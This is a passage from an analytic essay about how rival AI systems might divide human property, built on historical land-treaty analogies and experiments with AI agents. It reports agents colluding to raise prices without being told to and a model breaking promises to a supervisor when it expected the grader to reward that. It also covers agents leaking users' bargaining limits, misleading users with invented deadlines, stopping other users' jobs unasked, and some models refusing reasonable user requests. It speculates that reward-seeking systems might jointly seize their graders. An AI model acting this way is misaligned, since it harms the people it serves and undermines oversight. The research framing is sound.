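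The ban's defenders said that it prevented fraud and kept the peace. Both reasons appear in New York's constitution of 1777, and both were good ones. Speculators did cheat Native owners, who sometimes took revenge on uninvolved settlers. Kades replies that the government could have dealt with fraud without ending competition among buyers, by auctioning the land for its owners and giving them the proceeds minus expenses. This is his strongest argument that low prices were part of the ban's purpose, though officials might not have thought of an auction, or might have doubted that they could run an honest one.

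Kades accepts that a sole buyer facing a single owner cannot set the price alone. In his account, the United States also used bluffs and threats and exploited divisions among Native nations, but its most powerful method was settlement. Settlers spread smallpox, cleared forests and killed the game their Native neighbours lived on. Land with little game was worth less to its Native owners, so they would accept less for it. The government bought it, moved settlers in, and repeated the process further west.

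This method works much better for a sole buyer. In the example with two AI systems, suppose pollution lowers the land's value to its owner from 2 to 1 but leaves it worth 10 to the systems. Competing systems would still bid close to 10, but a sole buyer could now get the land for just over 1 instead of just over 2. An AI system with an exclusive zone could therefore gain by making human property less useful to humans, provided it did not spoil the property for itself.

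### Other explanations, and the use of force

Other scholars give different reasons for Marshall's ruling. Little (2023), in *Order, Economy, and Legality*, emphasises the settlers' desire for orderly titles. He also reports the lawyer Walter Echo-Hawk's charge that Marshall was protecting his own holdings, more than 240 square miles he had bought from Virginia. According to Little, the historian Lindsay Robertson thinks intelligent people created a catastrophe without meaning to. Purdy traces the opinion to a theory that societies progress from hunting to commerce, with different property rules at each stage. Seifert (2004), in *The Myth of Johnson v. M'Intosh*, reads the opinion as a national story resting on custom, and thinks it owes more to "cultural pragmatics" than to efficiency.

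These explanations mostly concern why Marshall ruled as he did. Kades could be wrong about Marshall's reasons and still be right about prices. He notes that judges often adopt a profitable custom without seeing why it is profitable. Allocation conventions among AI systems might likewise lower what humans earn, even if no system aimed to do so.

Some writers put more weight on the protection the ruling gave. Turtle Talk's *John LaVelle on the Uses and Abuses of Johnson v. McIntosh* (2025) presents an article that highlights the decision's "core protective legal feature". According to a discussion from the Independent Institute, the exclusive right shielded Native owners from fraudulent land companies but denied them competing offers. Open bidding helps owners only if they can tell an honest bid from a dishonest one. People might have the same difficulty judging offers from several AI systems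 that are far better at persuasion than they are.

Force is a more serious problem for an explanation based on bidding, because a second bidder would be little use to people who had just lost a war to the first. The historian Eric Foner (2006), in *How the Indians Lost Their Land*, reviews a book by the legal scholar Stuart Banner, who argues that the United States got much more land by purchase than by conquest. Foner replies that many purchases followed defeats. American troops won the Battle of Fallen Timbers in 1794, and a treaty then transferred most of Ohio for a fee. After the Creek War of 1814, Andrew Jackson made the defeated Creeks give up much of Georgia and Alabama.

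Kades thinks that Americans seldom fought for land because fighting was expensive, and that they would not pay more for land than it would cost to take it by force. If either AI system in the example could seize the plot at a cost of 3, neither would pay more than 3, and the owner would get between 2 and 3 with or without competition. If seizing it cost only 1, the owner might have to accept 1 for land worth 2. Competition therefore helps owners most when their property is expensive to take.

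Competition between powers can also discourage them from seizing what others own. According to Foner's summary of Banner, a power that seized Native land while France and Britain were competing for Native allies would have driven the owners to the other side. By the 1760s, one colonial dealer complained that it was very difficult to get land from Native owners "without paying too much for it". American independence then weakened the owners' position by ending rule from London, which had tried to avoid conflict with them. If AI systems agreed on exclusive zones, humans could lose a second buyer and a possible protector.

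### The temptation to buy in another's zone

Exclusive zones last only as long as each rival stays out of the others' zones. Suppose each of two AI systems has a zone where one plot comes up for sale every year. A system that keeps to its zone buys one plot for about 2 and gains 8. If it also enters the other's zone and offers slightly more than 2, it gains nearly 16 that year. But if the other system responds by bidding in both zones from then on, neither will gain much.

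Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the condition for two sellers to keep prices high without cheating, and it works equally well for buyers with zones. Each rival must value next year's gains at a fraction *δ* of this year's, where

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

Here *D* is a rival's gain in the year it cheats, *C* is its yearly gain if everyone keeps to the arrangement, and *N* is its yearly gain under open competition. With D = 16, C = 8 and N = 0, δ must be at least 0.5, which is not very demanding. Cheating is more tempting when there are more rivals. With five systems and five zones, a system that cheated could gain 40 in one year, so δ would have to be at least 0.8.

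Cheating is also more tempting when it is hard to detect. If the other system noticed only one in four intrusions, two systems would need a δ of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Cheating is easier to detect under exclusive zones than under a price agreement, because a land register shows who bought a field and where it is, while a secret discount can stay hidden for a long time.

### AI sellers that kept prices high

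In most experiments on competition among AI agents, the agents sell to human customers instead of buying from them. Like the landowners, these customers have no part in the agents' decisions and lose when the agents stop competing.

Keppo and colleagues ran a simulated market where agents set prices for similar products that each cost $1 to make. The agents were copies of a fairly small open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In each round, every agent saw up to 100 rounds of its own prices, sales and profits, along with its rivals' prices, but not the formula that determined how much customers bought. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-term profit, with a discount factor of 0.95, but did not tell them to cooperate. They ran each version of the market ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

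Two sellers competing normally would have charged about $1.47, and a single owner of both would have charged $1.92. The two agents settled on $1.80, 22 per cent above the competitive price. When the researchers told both to care only about the current round, the price fell to $1.47.

Adding more agents had an uneven effect. Keppo and colleagues compared every result with $1.47, although the competitive price falls as sellers join. The last two columns show the competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated from their demand formula, and how far prices rose above it.

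| Agents | Final price | Rise above $1.47 | Competitive price for that number | Rise above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Three agents did best. By the same formula, $2.00 is what a single owner of all three products would charge. Four agents took more than twice as long as three to settle on a price, and five never settled, so the last row uses the lowest price in the final round. Adding a fourth and fifth agent clearly helped customers but did not restore full competition. In a market with five AI buyers, people could still receive noticeably less for their property than it was worth to the buyers.

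Some differences between the agents also limited the rise in prices. When only one agent took the future into account, the rise was 10 per cent. When one had no access to the other's past prices, it was 7 per cent. Keppo and colleagues also paired a language model with a much simpler program that learns by trial and error which prices are profitable. The language model held its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the program kept changing its own. The two never settled, and prices ended 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level. Pairing a larger language model with a smaller one hardly helped customers. The smaller model learned to follow the larger one, and the rise was 21 per cent.

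Rival AI systems from different companies might be more like this last pair than like a language model and a trial-and-error program. The leading companies all build large language models and train them on much of the same text. Their systems could still differ in their goals, their patience and the information available to them, and those differences did lower prices.

When the researchers repeated some of the tests with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, prices stayed far above the competitive level despite such differences. Two patient agents raised prices by 57 per cent. The rise was still 36 per cent when one was impatient and 42 per cent when one had less information. Each figure comes from only five runs, but the results are a reason to doubt that differences between more capable systems would be enough to restore competition.

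### Whether the agents punish cheating

High prices do not prove that agents share a convention. Each agent might charge a lot out of habit, whatever the others do. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for this by copying a running market. In one copy, they forced an agent to cut its price for a single round, and in the other they left it alone. If both agents had been charging 1.81 and the forced cut was to 1.63, a rival that matched it would charge 1.63 in the next round of the altered copy and 1.81 in the other. A rival that ignored the cut would charge the same price in both.

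Even a seller that cared only about current profit would match part of a rival's price cut, so Tran and Yu counted a response as punishment only if it was larger than that and the cut was unprofitable for the rival. Of nine language models they tested in a pricing market without extra training, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met this standard. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. The agents in Keppo and colleagues' market also often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war, but given Tran and Yu's finding, this is weak evidence that they would have fought one.

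Tran and Yu then trained a very small language model against different opponents. Against copies of itself, the model learned to add a fixed amount to its costs, which kept prices near the competitive level. It learned to set a high price and keep it there when the opponent copied its last price, and to match price cuts when the opponent kept undercutting it. Two copies of the model trained against the copier earned about as much as two trained against the undercutter. But only the copies trained against the undercutter could make cheating unprofitable. They did so in four of nine training runs, and small price cuts were still profitable.

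The difference would matter to people trying to sell to AI systems. If the systems paid low prices out of habit, a single outside bidder could enter a zone and offer a little more without retaliation, whereas it would have to expect retaliation if they punished intruders. Tran and Yu's results suggest that most models so far would not punish an intruder, but that they could learn to do so as a by-product of training against aggressive rivals.

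### When a few large firms compete

In other experiments, agents choose how much to produce and the market sets the price, which economists call Cournot competition. If all the firms hold back production, they can drive up the price.

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) used GPT-4, a 2023 model, to run firms that chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering costs. In nine experiments with two firms, production fell to as little as half the competitive level. Average prices ranged from 10 to more than 80 per cent above the competitive price, and sometimes reached twice that price.

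With five firms of different sizes, prices rose by 12 to 32 per cent. The four larger firms held back production. The smallest, with 5 per cent of the market, produced more than it would have under normal competition and earned more than twice as much. It was too small to bring the high price down, so it could profit from the others' restraint. A small AI system might likewise buy in other systems' zones without ending the arrangement, but it would also be too small to raise what most people were paid.

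Larger firms had a much bigger effect. Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the two largest firms, which together held 60 per cent of the market, with programs that always chose the most profitable response to the previous round. Prices fell almost to the competitive level, and the remaining GPT-4 firms adjusted. Competition from the firms big enough to move the price was enough to lower it for customers.

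The GPT-4 firms invested sensibly and competed well against other kinds of opponent, so Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the firms restricted production deliberately. This evidence makes incompetence a less likely explanation, but it does not show whether a firm would have punished a rival for producing more, which Tran and Yu designed their test to find out.

### Dividing the market

In the experiment closest to exclusive zones, from 2024, Lin and colleagues had language-model agents run firms that could each make several products. The agents could remember earlier rounds but could not talk to each other, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still came to divide the market, with each firm concentrating on different products. Customers could still buy every product, but from fewer sellers.

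In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment with six pairs of agents, three of which combined different models. They ran it 90 times under each of three conditions. With no rule against collusion, half the runs ended in severe collusion. Banning collusion in the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent of runs when a separate program checked market results for signs of collusion and imposed penalties set out in a public rulebook.

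Keppo and colleagues had more success with instructions. When they told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, most pairs charged barely more than their costs, well below the normal competitive price. The two studies used different models and markets, so it is hard to say why only one set of agents obeyed. A company that profits from high prices also has little reason to give its agents such an instruction.

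The penalties worked because the agents could not escape or overrule the program that imposed them. A competition authority could enforce penalties in the same way on AI systems that depended on human courts and infrastructure. If the systems no longer had that dependence, an enforcer would need their consent, and they would have little reason to accept one that made them pay more for human property.

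### From customers to owners

These experiments suggest that people who trade with AI systems would want many buyers with different aims and methods, including at least a few large ones that would bid wherever it was profitable. They would also want to stop buyers from seeing each other's private offers, since information about rivals makes it easier to detect when one of them breaks an agreement not to compete. Public land registers are difficult in this respect because they protect owners' titles but also help rivals check that nobody has crossed into another's zone.

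AI systems with real power might not behave like the agents in these markets. The researchers told the agents to make profits, and the agents had no customers' welfare to weigh against profit. A system that gave some weight to human interests might pay more than it had to. One that wanted resources to defeat its rivals might bid very high for a power station to stop them from getting it. The owner would benefit for as long as the systems still chose to pay.

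The stakes were also small. A simulated firm that lost a price war earned less for a few hundred rounds. If an AI system lost a contest for chips or electricity, it might no longer be able to compete. That risk could make it more likely to keep a peaceful division of resources, or to break one before its rival did.

The customers in these pricing and production experiments were simulated with formulas. They could always refuse to buy and keep their money, so the worst that could happen to them was a high price. A landowner who refuses a low offer is safe only if the buyer would lose more by seizing the land than by buying it. No agent in the experiments could take a customer's money without selling something, so the results cannot show whether the agents would have preferred theft to trade.

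## Humans as the makers and principals of AI systems

An AI system that could seize land might pay for it instead, because its makers trained it to respect owners or because the person it works for told it to. The Taíno had no such protection in 1493, since they had not made the two crowns and could not instruct them. In the condition for leaving a holding alone, *w* is what a rival would give up to respect human interests or instructions. If robbing people who can do no damage and have nothing to sell would not make other owners feel less safe, *w* is the only term that could protect them.

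When AI systems divide resources, people could have their interests represented by negotiating directly, sending an AI agent to bargain on their instructions, or relying on some of the rival systems to care about them. Negotiating directly lets people speak for themselves, but systems that don't care about them will respond only to what people can threaten or offer. An agent can represent people only as well as it can bargain, and only while it stays loyal. A system that cares about people might leave them a share without consulting them, but they would then depend on its idea of what was good for them.

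### No African seat at Berlin

In November 1884 the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, opened a conference in Berlin on trade and territory in Africa. Fourteen states took part, including the United States and the Ottoman Empire, but there were no African delegates. By February 1885 the conference had agreed on free trade in the Congo basin and free navigation on the Congo and Niger rivers. A power that took a new stretch of African coast also had to notify the others and keep enough authority there to protect existing rights. European governments drew most of Africa's borders over the following decades, usually in treaties between two powers, and not at the conference, as is commonly believed.

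On paper, the delegates gave African interests some weight, promising to watch over the survival of the native peoples and to improve their moral and material condition. John Kasson, an American delegate, also wanted to require the voluntary consent of people whose land a power took. The chairman replied that this touched on delicate questions, and the conference did not adopt his proposal.

Leopold II, king of the Belgians, had treaties with several hundred chiefs in the Congo basin, though many of them can hardly have understood what they were signing. He used the treaties to support his claim against other Europeans and presented his private association as a humanitarian project. Most of the powers recognised the association's claim around the time of the Berlin conference. From the 1890s, Leopold's officials and the companies he licensed forced people to collect rubber by taking hostages,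 flogging and killing. Violence, hunger and disease may have killed millions, though nobody kept count. Belgium took over the colony only in 1908, after missionaries and campaigners had publicised the abuses for years.

Giving Africans a seat at Berlin might not have prevented this. China was one of the nine countries that signed the treaty of 1922, and it still lost Manchuria. But African delegates could at least have disputed Leopold's account of what was good for the Congo, which nobody else there had much reason to do.

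### How little concern would be enough

*Partial alignment* means that an AI system gives human interests some weight, though less than its makers intended. Even a small weight could protect what people need most. Suppose a town has three power stations, and taking each one is worth 10 units to an AI system. Losing one station would do the town 10 units of harm, because it has power to spare. Losing a second would do another 100, and losing the last, which runs the hospital and the water pumps, would do another 1,000. If the system counts each unit of human harm as a fiftieth of a unit of its own, and has no other reason to hold back, it would take two stations but leave the last, because the 1,000 units of harm would count as 20 against a gain of 10.

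| Station lost | Further loss to the town | What the system counts | What the system gains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 10 | 0.2 | 10 | It takes the station |
| One of two | 100 | 2 | 10 | It takes the station |
| The last | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | It leaves the station |

The town keeps only one of its three stations, the most important one. It would keep two if the system gave human losses more than a tenth of the weight it gives its own, and all three only if the system cared about the town at least as much as about itself. So a little concern for humans can keep them from starving and still let them lose most of their property.

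This works only if the system understands what people would lose. Suppose it thinks the town could manage with a few small generators, and puts the loss of the last station at 400 instead of 1,000. Weighted at a fiftieth, that loss counts as 8, less than the gain of 10, so the system takes the station. More concern would correct this mistake, since at a fortieth the loss would count as 10. But if the system believed people would be happier without the station, perhaps in a settlement where machines looked after them, more concern would make it more determined to move them there. People could correct that belief only if the system asked them and took their answer seriously, so concern is much safer when people also have a say.

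### Britain's allies at Ghent

Concern for a third party can also fail because a rival offers something in return for dropping it. During the War of 1812, many Native nations around the Great Lakes fought on Britain's side against the United States, hoping to stop American settlement. At peace talks in Ghent in August 1814, which included no Native delegates, the British negotiators demanded a permanent territory for these allies, where neither Britain nor the United States could buy land. The territory would also have shielded Canada. The Americans refused, and pointed out that perhaps 100,000 of their citizens already lived there.

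By October Britain had dropped the demand. It had been at war with France for most of two decades and was not willing to prolong another war over this. In the final treaty, the United States instead promised to restore the possessions and rights that the Native nations had held in 1811. The American government made peace with many of those nations the next year but gave back hardly any land. It told Andrew Jackson to keep this promise to the Creeks, who had lost much of Georgia and Alabama to him. Jackson ignored the instruction, and Britain did not press the matter.

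Britain probably did care about its allies, but it cared more about peace. A partly aligned AI system could weigh the interests of the people it protects in the same way. Suppose a station is worth 20 to a town and 10 to a rival system, and the town's protector counts the town's losses at a quarter of its own. The protector would lose 5 if the rival took the station. The rival can offer it 7 to stand aside, perhaps in chips or in concessions on another dispute. The protector then comes out 2 ahead and the rival 3 ahead, while the town loses 20. To be safe from any such offer, the town would need a protector that counted the town's losses at half or more of its own. A negotiator with many demands also has to give some up, and will tend to start with those it cares about least.

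### Common ground among partly aligned systems

One reader replied to *A Common-Sense Case* that systems with some concern for humans would probably band together. The reader argued that these partly aligned systems would naturally unite around human interests because they all share that concern, whereas systems that seek power for unrelated goals have nothing in common. The reader thought the misaligned systems might form an opposing bloc out of necessity, and compared the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War.

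Some arithmetic supports the reply. Suppose ten systems control 10 units of resources each. Each values a unit spent on its own aims at 1 and a unit spent on people at 0.2, whichever system spends it. If every system spends everything on its own aims, each gets a value of 10. If they all spend everything on people, each gets 0.2 × 100 = 20. All ten would therefore prefer spending everything on people, although each cares five times as much about its own aims.

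But a system that alone gave its 10 units to people would lose 10 and gain only 2. It would do better to let the other nine give. The systems would therefore need an enforceable agreement. The power to make binding promises could help them exclude humans, but here it would help humans. Ten systems would gain from such an agreement if each valued a unit spent on people at more than a tenth of a unit spent on itself, but two systems would need to value it at more than half.

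The essay's author agreed that this argument was stronger than the one the essay attacked, but maintained that many people hold the weaker view that wholly misaligned systems would keep each other in check. This reply does not show that partly aligned systems would fail to coordinate around human interests.

A more serious difficulty is that the systems might mean different things by human interests. If one wanted people to be free, another wanted them to be calm and a third wanted there to be as many of them as possible, each would value only its own version and they would have little to agree on. If they all shared the same mistaken version, they would agree easily and carry out the mistake on a huge scale. The precedent of the wartime Allies is also somewhat worrying, because at Yalta in 1945 the American, British and Soviet leaders settled Poland's eastern border with no Polish representative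 present.

### What training instils

Makers can try to give a system concern for people, but training rewards behavior, and the same behavior can come from different motives. During training, an automated process called a *grader* scores the model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that cares about its users will behave the same way as one that cares about its score.

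Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took snapshots of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run that aimed only at ability, without safety training, and trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish some coding work.

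A late snapshot broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Further training therefore made the model much more sensitive to what it thought would score well. On 14 coding tests, late snapshots also followed the grader's preferences on harmless matters of style more often than early ones did. In a separate experiment, training an open-weight OpenAI model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

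These results come mostly from one training run without the safety training that models receive before release, so they are better evidence of the effects of training for ability alone than of how released models behave. Safety training might replace the interest in scores with real concern for people, or it might just teach a model that graders reward the appearance of concern. It would be hard to tell from ordinary tests which had happened. Højmark and colleagues show GPT-5.5 treating a conflict between grader and user as a test and siding with the user for that reason.

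When dividing resources, a model that wanted a high score would have a *w* that depended on who was grading it. While people ran the graders, it might respect human property as scrupulously as a model that cared about people. Once people could no longer score or retrain it, it would have no reason to keep respecting that property. If several rival systems were like this, they would share an interest in who controlled the scoring, and they might find it easier to take over the graders together than to keep pleasing people.

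### Agents that bargain for people

People who have their own AI agents do not have to rely on rival systems to care about them. Companies already sell such agents, including one from Pine AI that disputes customers' bills over the phone. If every rival system tried to get the most for itself, people would need agents capable enough to compete with those systems.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which copies of its model Claude bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. After Claude interviewed each person, that person's agent had $100 to spend and traded without further contact with them. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less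 as the buyer, compared with a median price of $12. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

People with the weaker agent did not notice the difference. They rated its deals just as fair as the stronger agent's, and 11 of the 28 people who had used both models in the mixed markets preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference, so people could not make up for a weak agent with better instructions.

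Other experiments support this. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had older models bargain over electronics, vehicles and houses. Against a strong opponent, weaker sellers took in 9.5 per cent less on average than a strong seller, and weaker buyers paid about 2 per cent more. One small model agreed to prices above its user's budget in almost 12 per cent of cases. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply contracts. At least one side accepted a loss in 22.4 per cent of deals between the weakest models, 0.6 per cent of deals in the middle group and none between the strongest.

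These gaps would matter more if companies kept their best models to themselves, because everyone else would then have to bargain through weaker ones. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reports two proposed remedies: a basic agent for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It also argues that agents could reduce some existing inequalities, such as the power of online platforms over their users. A good agent could help someone who now faces a large company alone. But credentials would do little for people if a stronger system could take their property without bargaining.

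An agent can also fail its user by being disloyal. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models on refunds, medical bills, deposits and private sales. The models reached the right outcome without exceeding their authority or revealing secrets in 6 to 75 per cent of cases, compared with 92 per cent for a simple program written with inside knowledge of the test. Of the agreements the models reached, 48 per cent breached a duty to the user. Many agents told the other side the worst terms their user would accept, and the scripted opponent then offered exactly those terms. The simple program normally captured 70 per cent of the available gain, but it captured none after Liu added one sentence that disclosed the user's limit.

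Liu notes that today's models often fail to exploit such a slip, so the opponent was unusually harsh. It may fairly represent an AI system that bargains much better than current ones. The tests did not include the leading companies' best models, but *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 revealing its user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental.

Making agents more guarded can make them less helpful to their own users. Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, and three of them failed more than half the time, mostly by refusing reasonable requests from their own users. Telling models to be loyal, or training them to be, reduced one kind of failure but increased the other. Li works for Pine AI, which has an interest in the subject, but the tests are public, so other researchers can check the result.

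People do better if they stay involved. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that worked from a written description of a user's wishes with agents that could consult the user. Another AI model played the user. Over 11,200 runs, consulting the user raised that side's payout by 13.7 per cent on average. A user who just answered "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing, and one who took part only at the start gained 7 per cent. But in 14.3 per cent of games with a user, the agent misled or pressured them, for example by misreporting an offer or inventing a deadline. Someone who relied on an agent's reports of a negotiation among AI systems would often have no other way to learn what the systems had said.

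### One agent each or one for everybody

Even perfectly loyal agents could leave people worse off if they interfered with each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent serving a whole group with a separate agent for each member. In its 77 scenarios, the users' wishes competed for something scarce but left room for compromise. The scenarios covered four settings, in which groups shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a food order or booking, or a queue for publishing software.

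The single agent did better in every setting. With the computing budget, separate agents built on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result when they could send each other messages and 7 per cent without messages. One agent acting for everybody achieved 64 per cent. In larger groups, many of the separate agents never did anything. Agents arranging a shared order or booking often completed it before reading the messages in which other agents had said what their users needed.

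The models also differed widely in how they treated other users. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so the Opus agents may have given up a gain for the group by leaving other users' jobs alone. This is modest evidence that training can give a system some respect for the resources of people it does not work for, at least when the stakes are small.

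If billions of people each sent an agent to bargain with a few powerful systems, their agents would probably have these problems on a much larger scale. One agent for all of humanity would coordinate better, but whoever instructed it would decide whose wishes counted, and a single flaw in it would affect everybody. Paliskara and colleagues tested a compromise in which each user kept a separate agent and an extra agent, with no user of its own, directed the rest. When the researchers told this leader to put the most valuable work first, groups of four and eight did better than with one shared agent. The leader was less successful in groups of sixteen, so we can learn little from the experiment about how to represent a country.

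### Obedient systems with few owners

The envoys whom Ferdinand, Isabella and John sent to Tordesillas followed their instructions and got terms that suited the crowns, but the Taíno were absent. AI systems could likewise obey their principals perfectly and still leave out most of humanity.

Suppose two systems work for different companies, each with 1,000 owners, and divide the land of a region where ten million people live. Each system gives great weight to its owners' instructions and none to anyone else's. An owner's instructions would count heavily in a dispute over that owner's house, but the systems could take anyone else's house without disobeying anybody. Training them to follow instructions more exactly would not help the other 9,998,000 people. Those people would need laws that bound the owners, some control over what the systems ran on, or systems with enough concern for outsiders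 to refuse an order.

Owners might not do well either. A shareholder may also drink the water their company pollutes, and a system told to raise the share price would serve their financial interests but harm their health. The owners could give it better instructions, but competition would discourage them from checking its decisions closely. A board that insisted on reviewing every deal before approving it would lose business to a rival whose system could agree within seconds, so companies might be unable to slow down alone even if all their directors preferred to.

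A system that could refuse its owners' orders for the sake of other people would protect more of humanity, but its owners would have less control over it. If its idea of the public good were wrong, they might not be able to stop it. Makers therefore have to choose how far a system should follow its principals rather than its own judgement of everyone's interests.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

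In November 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about a related choice, whether to hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some of Anthropic's employees think humanity will do this, and in many cases should, once it is safe. They argue that if AI makes better decisions about disease or disasters, people will die if humans refuse to let it decide. They compare this with self-driving cars, which they think should replace human drivers once statistics show that the cars are safer.

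Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though he has also said that humans should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources to people according to what the systems thought made sense to reward, and said that this judgement could derive from human values. People in such an economy would receive resources, but their say in how those resources were divided would depend on how the systems learned human values and whether people could overrule them.

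Executives at rival companies objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that curing cancer in exchange for all human control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

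In a reply quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", even if an autocrat or an AI made better decisions. He also opposed AI companies seizing power, whether for themselves or to give it to an AI. Castro (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he was distinguishing AI that governs people from AI that does particular jobs for them, such as driving a car or designing a drug.

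All three men say publicly that people should go on governing themselves, while their companies build systems that act with less and less supervision. The difficult cases lie between doing a job for someone and governing. An agent that sells one person's bicycle is doing a job. But if agents made most of a country's contracts for land, power and credit, how they bargained would decide who got what, although nobody had voted to let them. People could keep some control by making their agents ask before signing anything hard to undo, such as a sale of land or a lasting promise not to compete. People would then lose some deals to faster rivals, and they would need to understand what they were approving.
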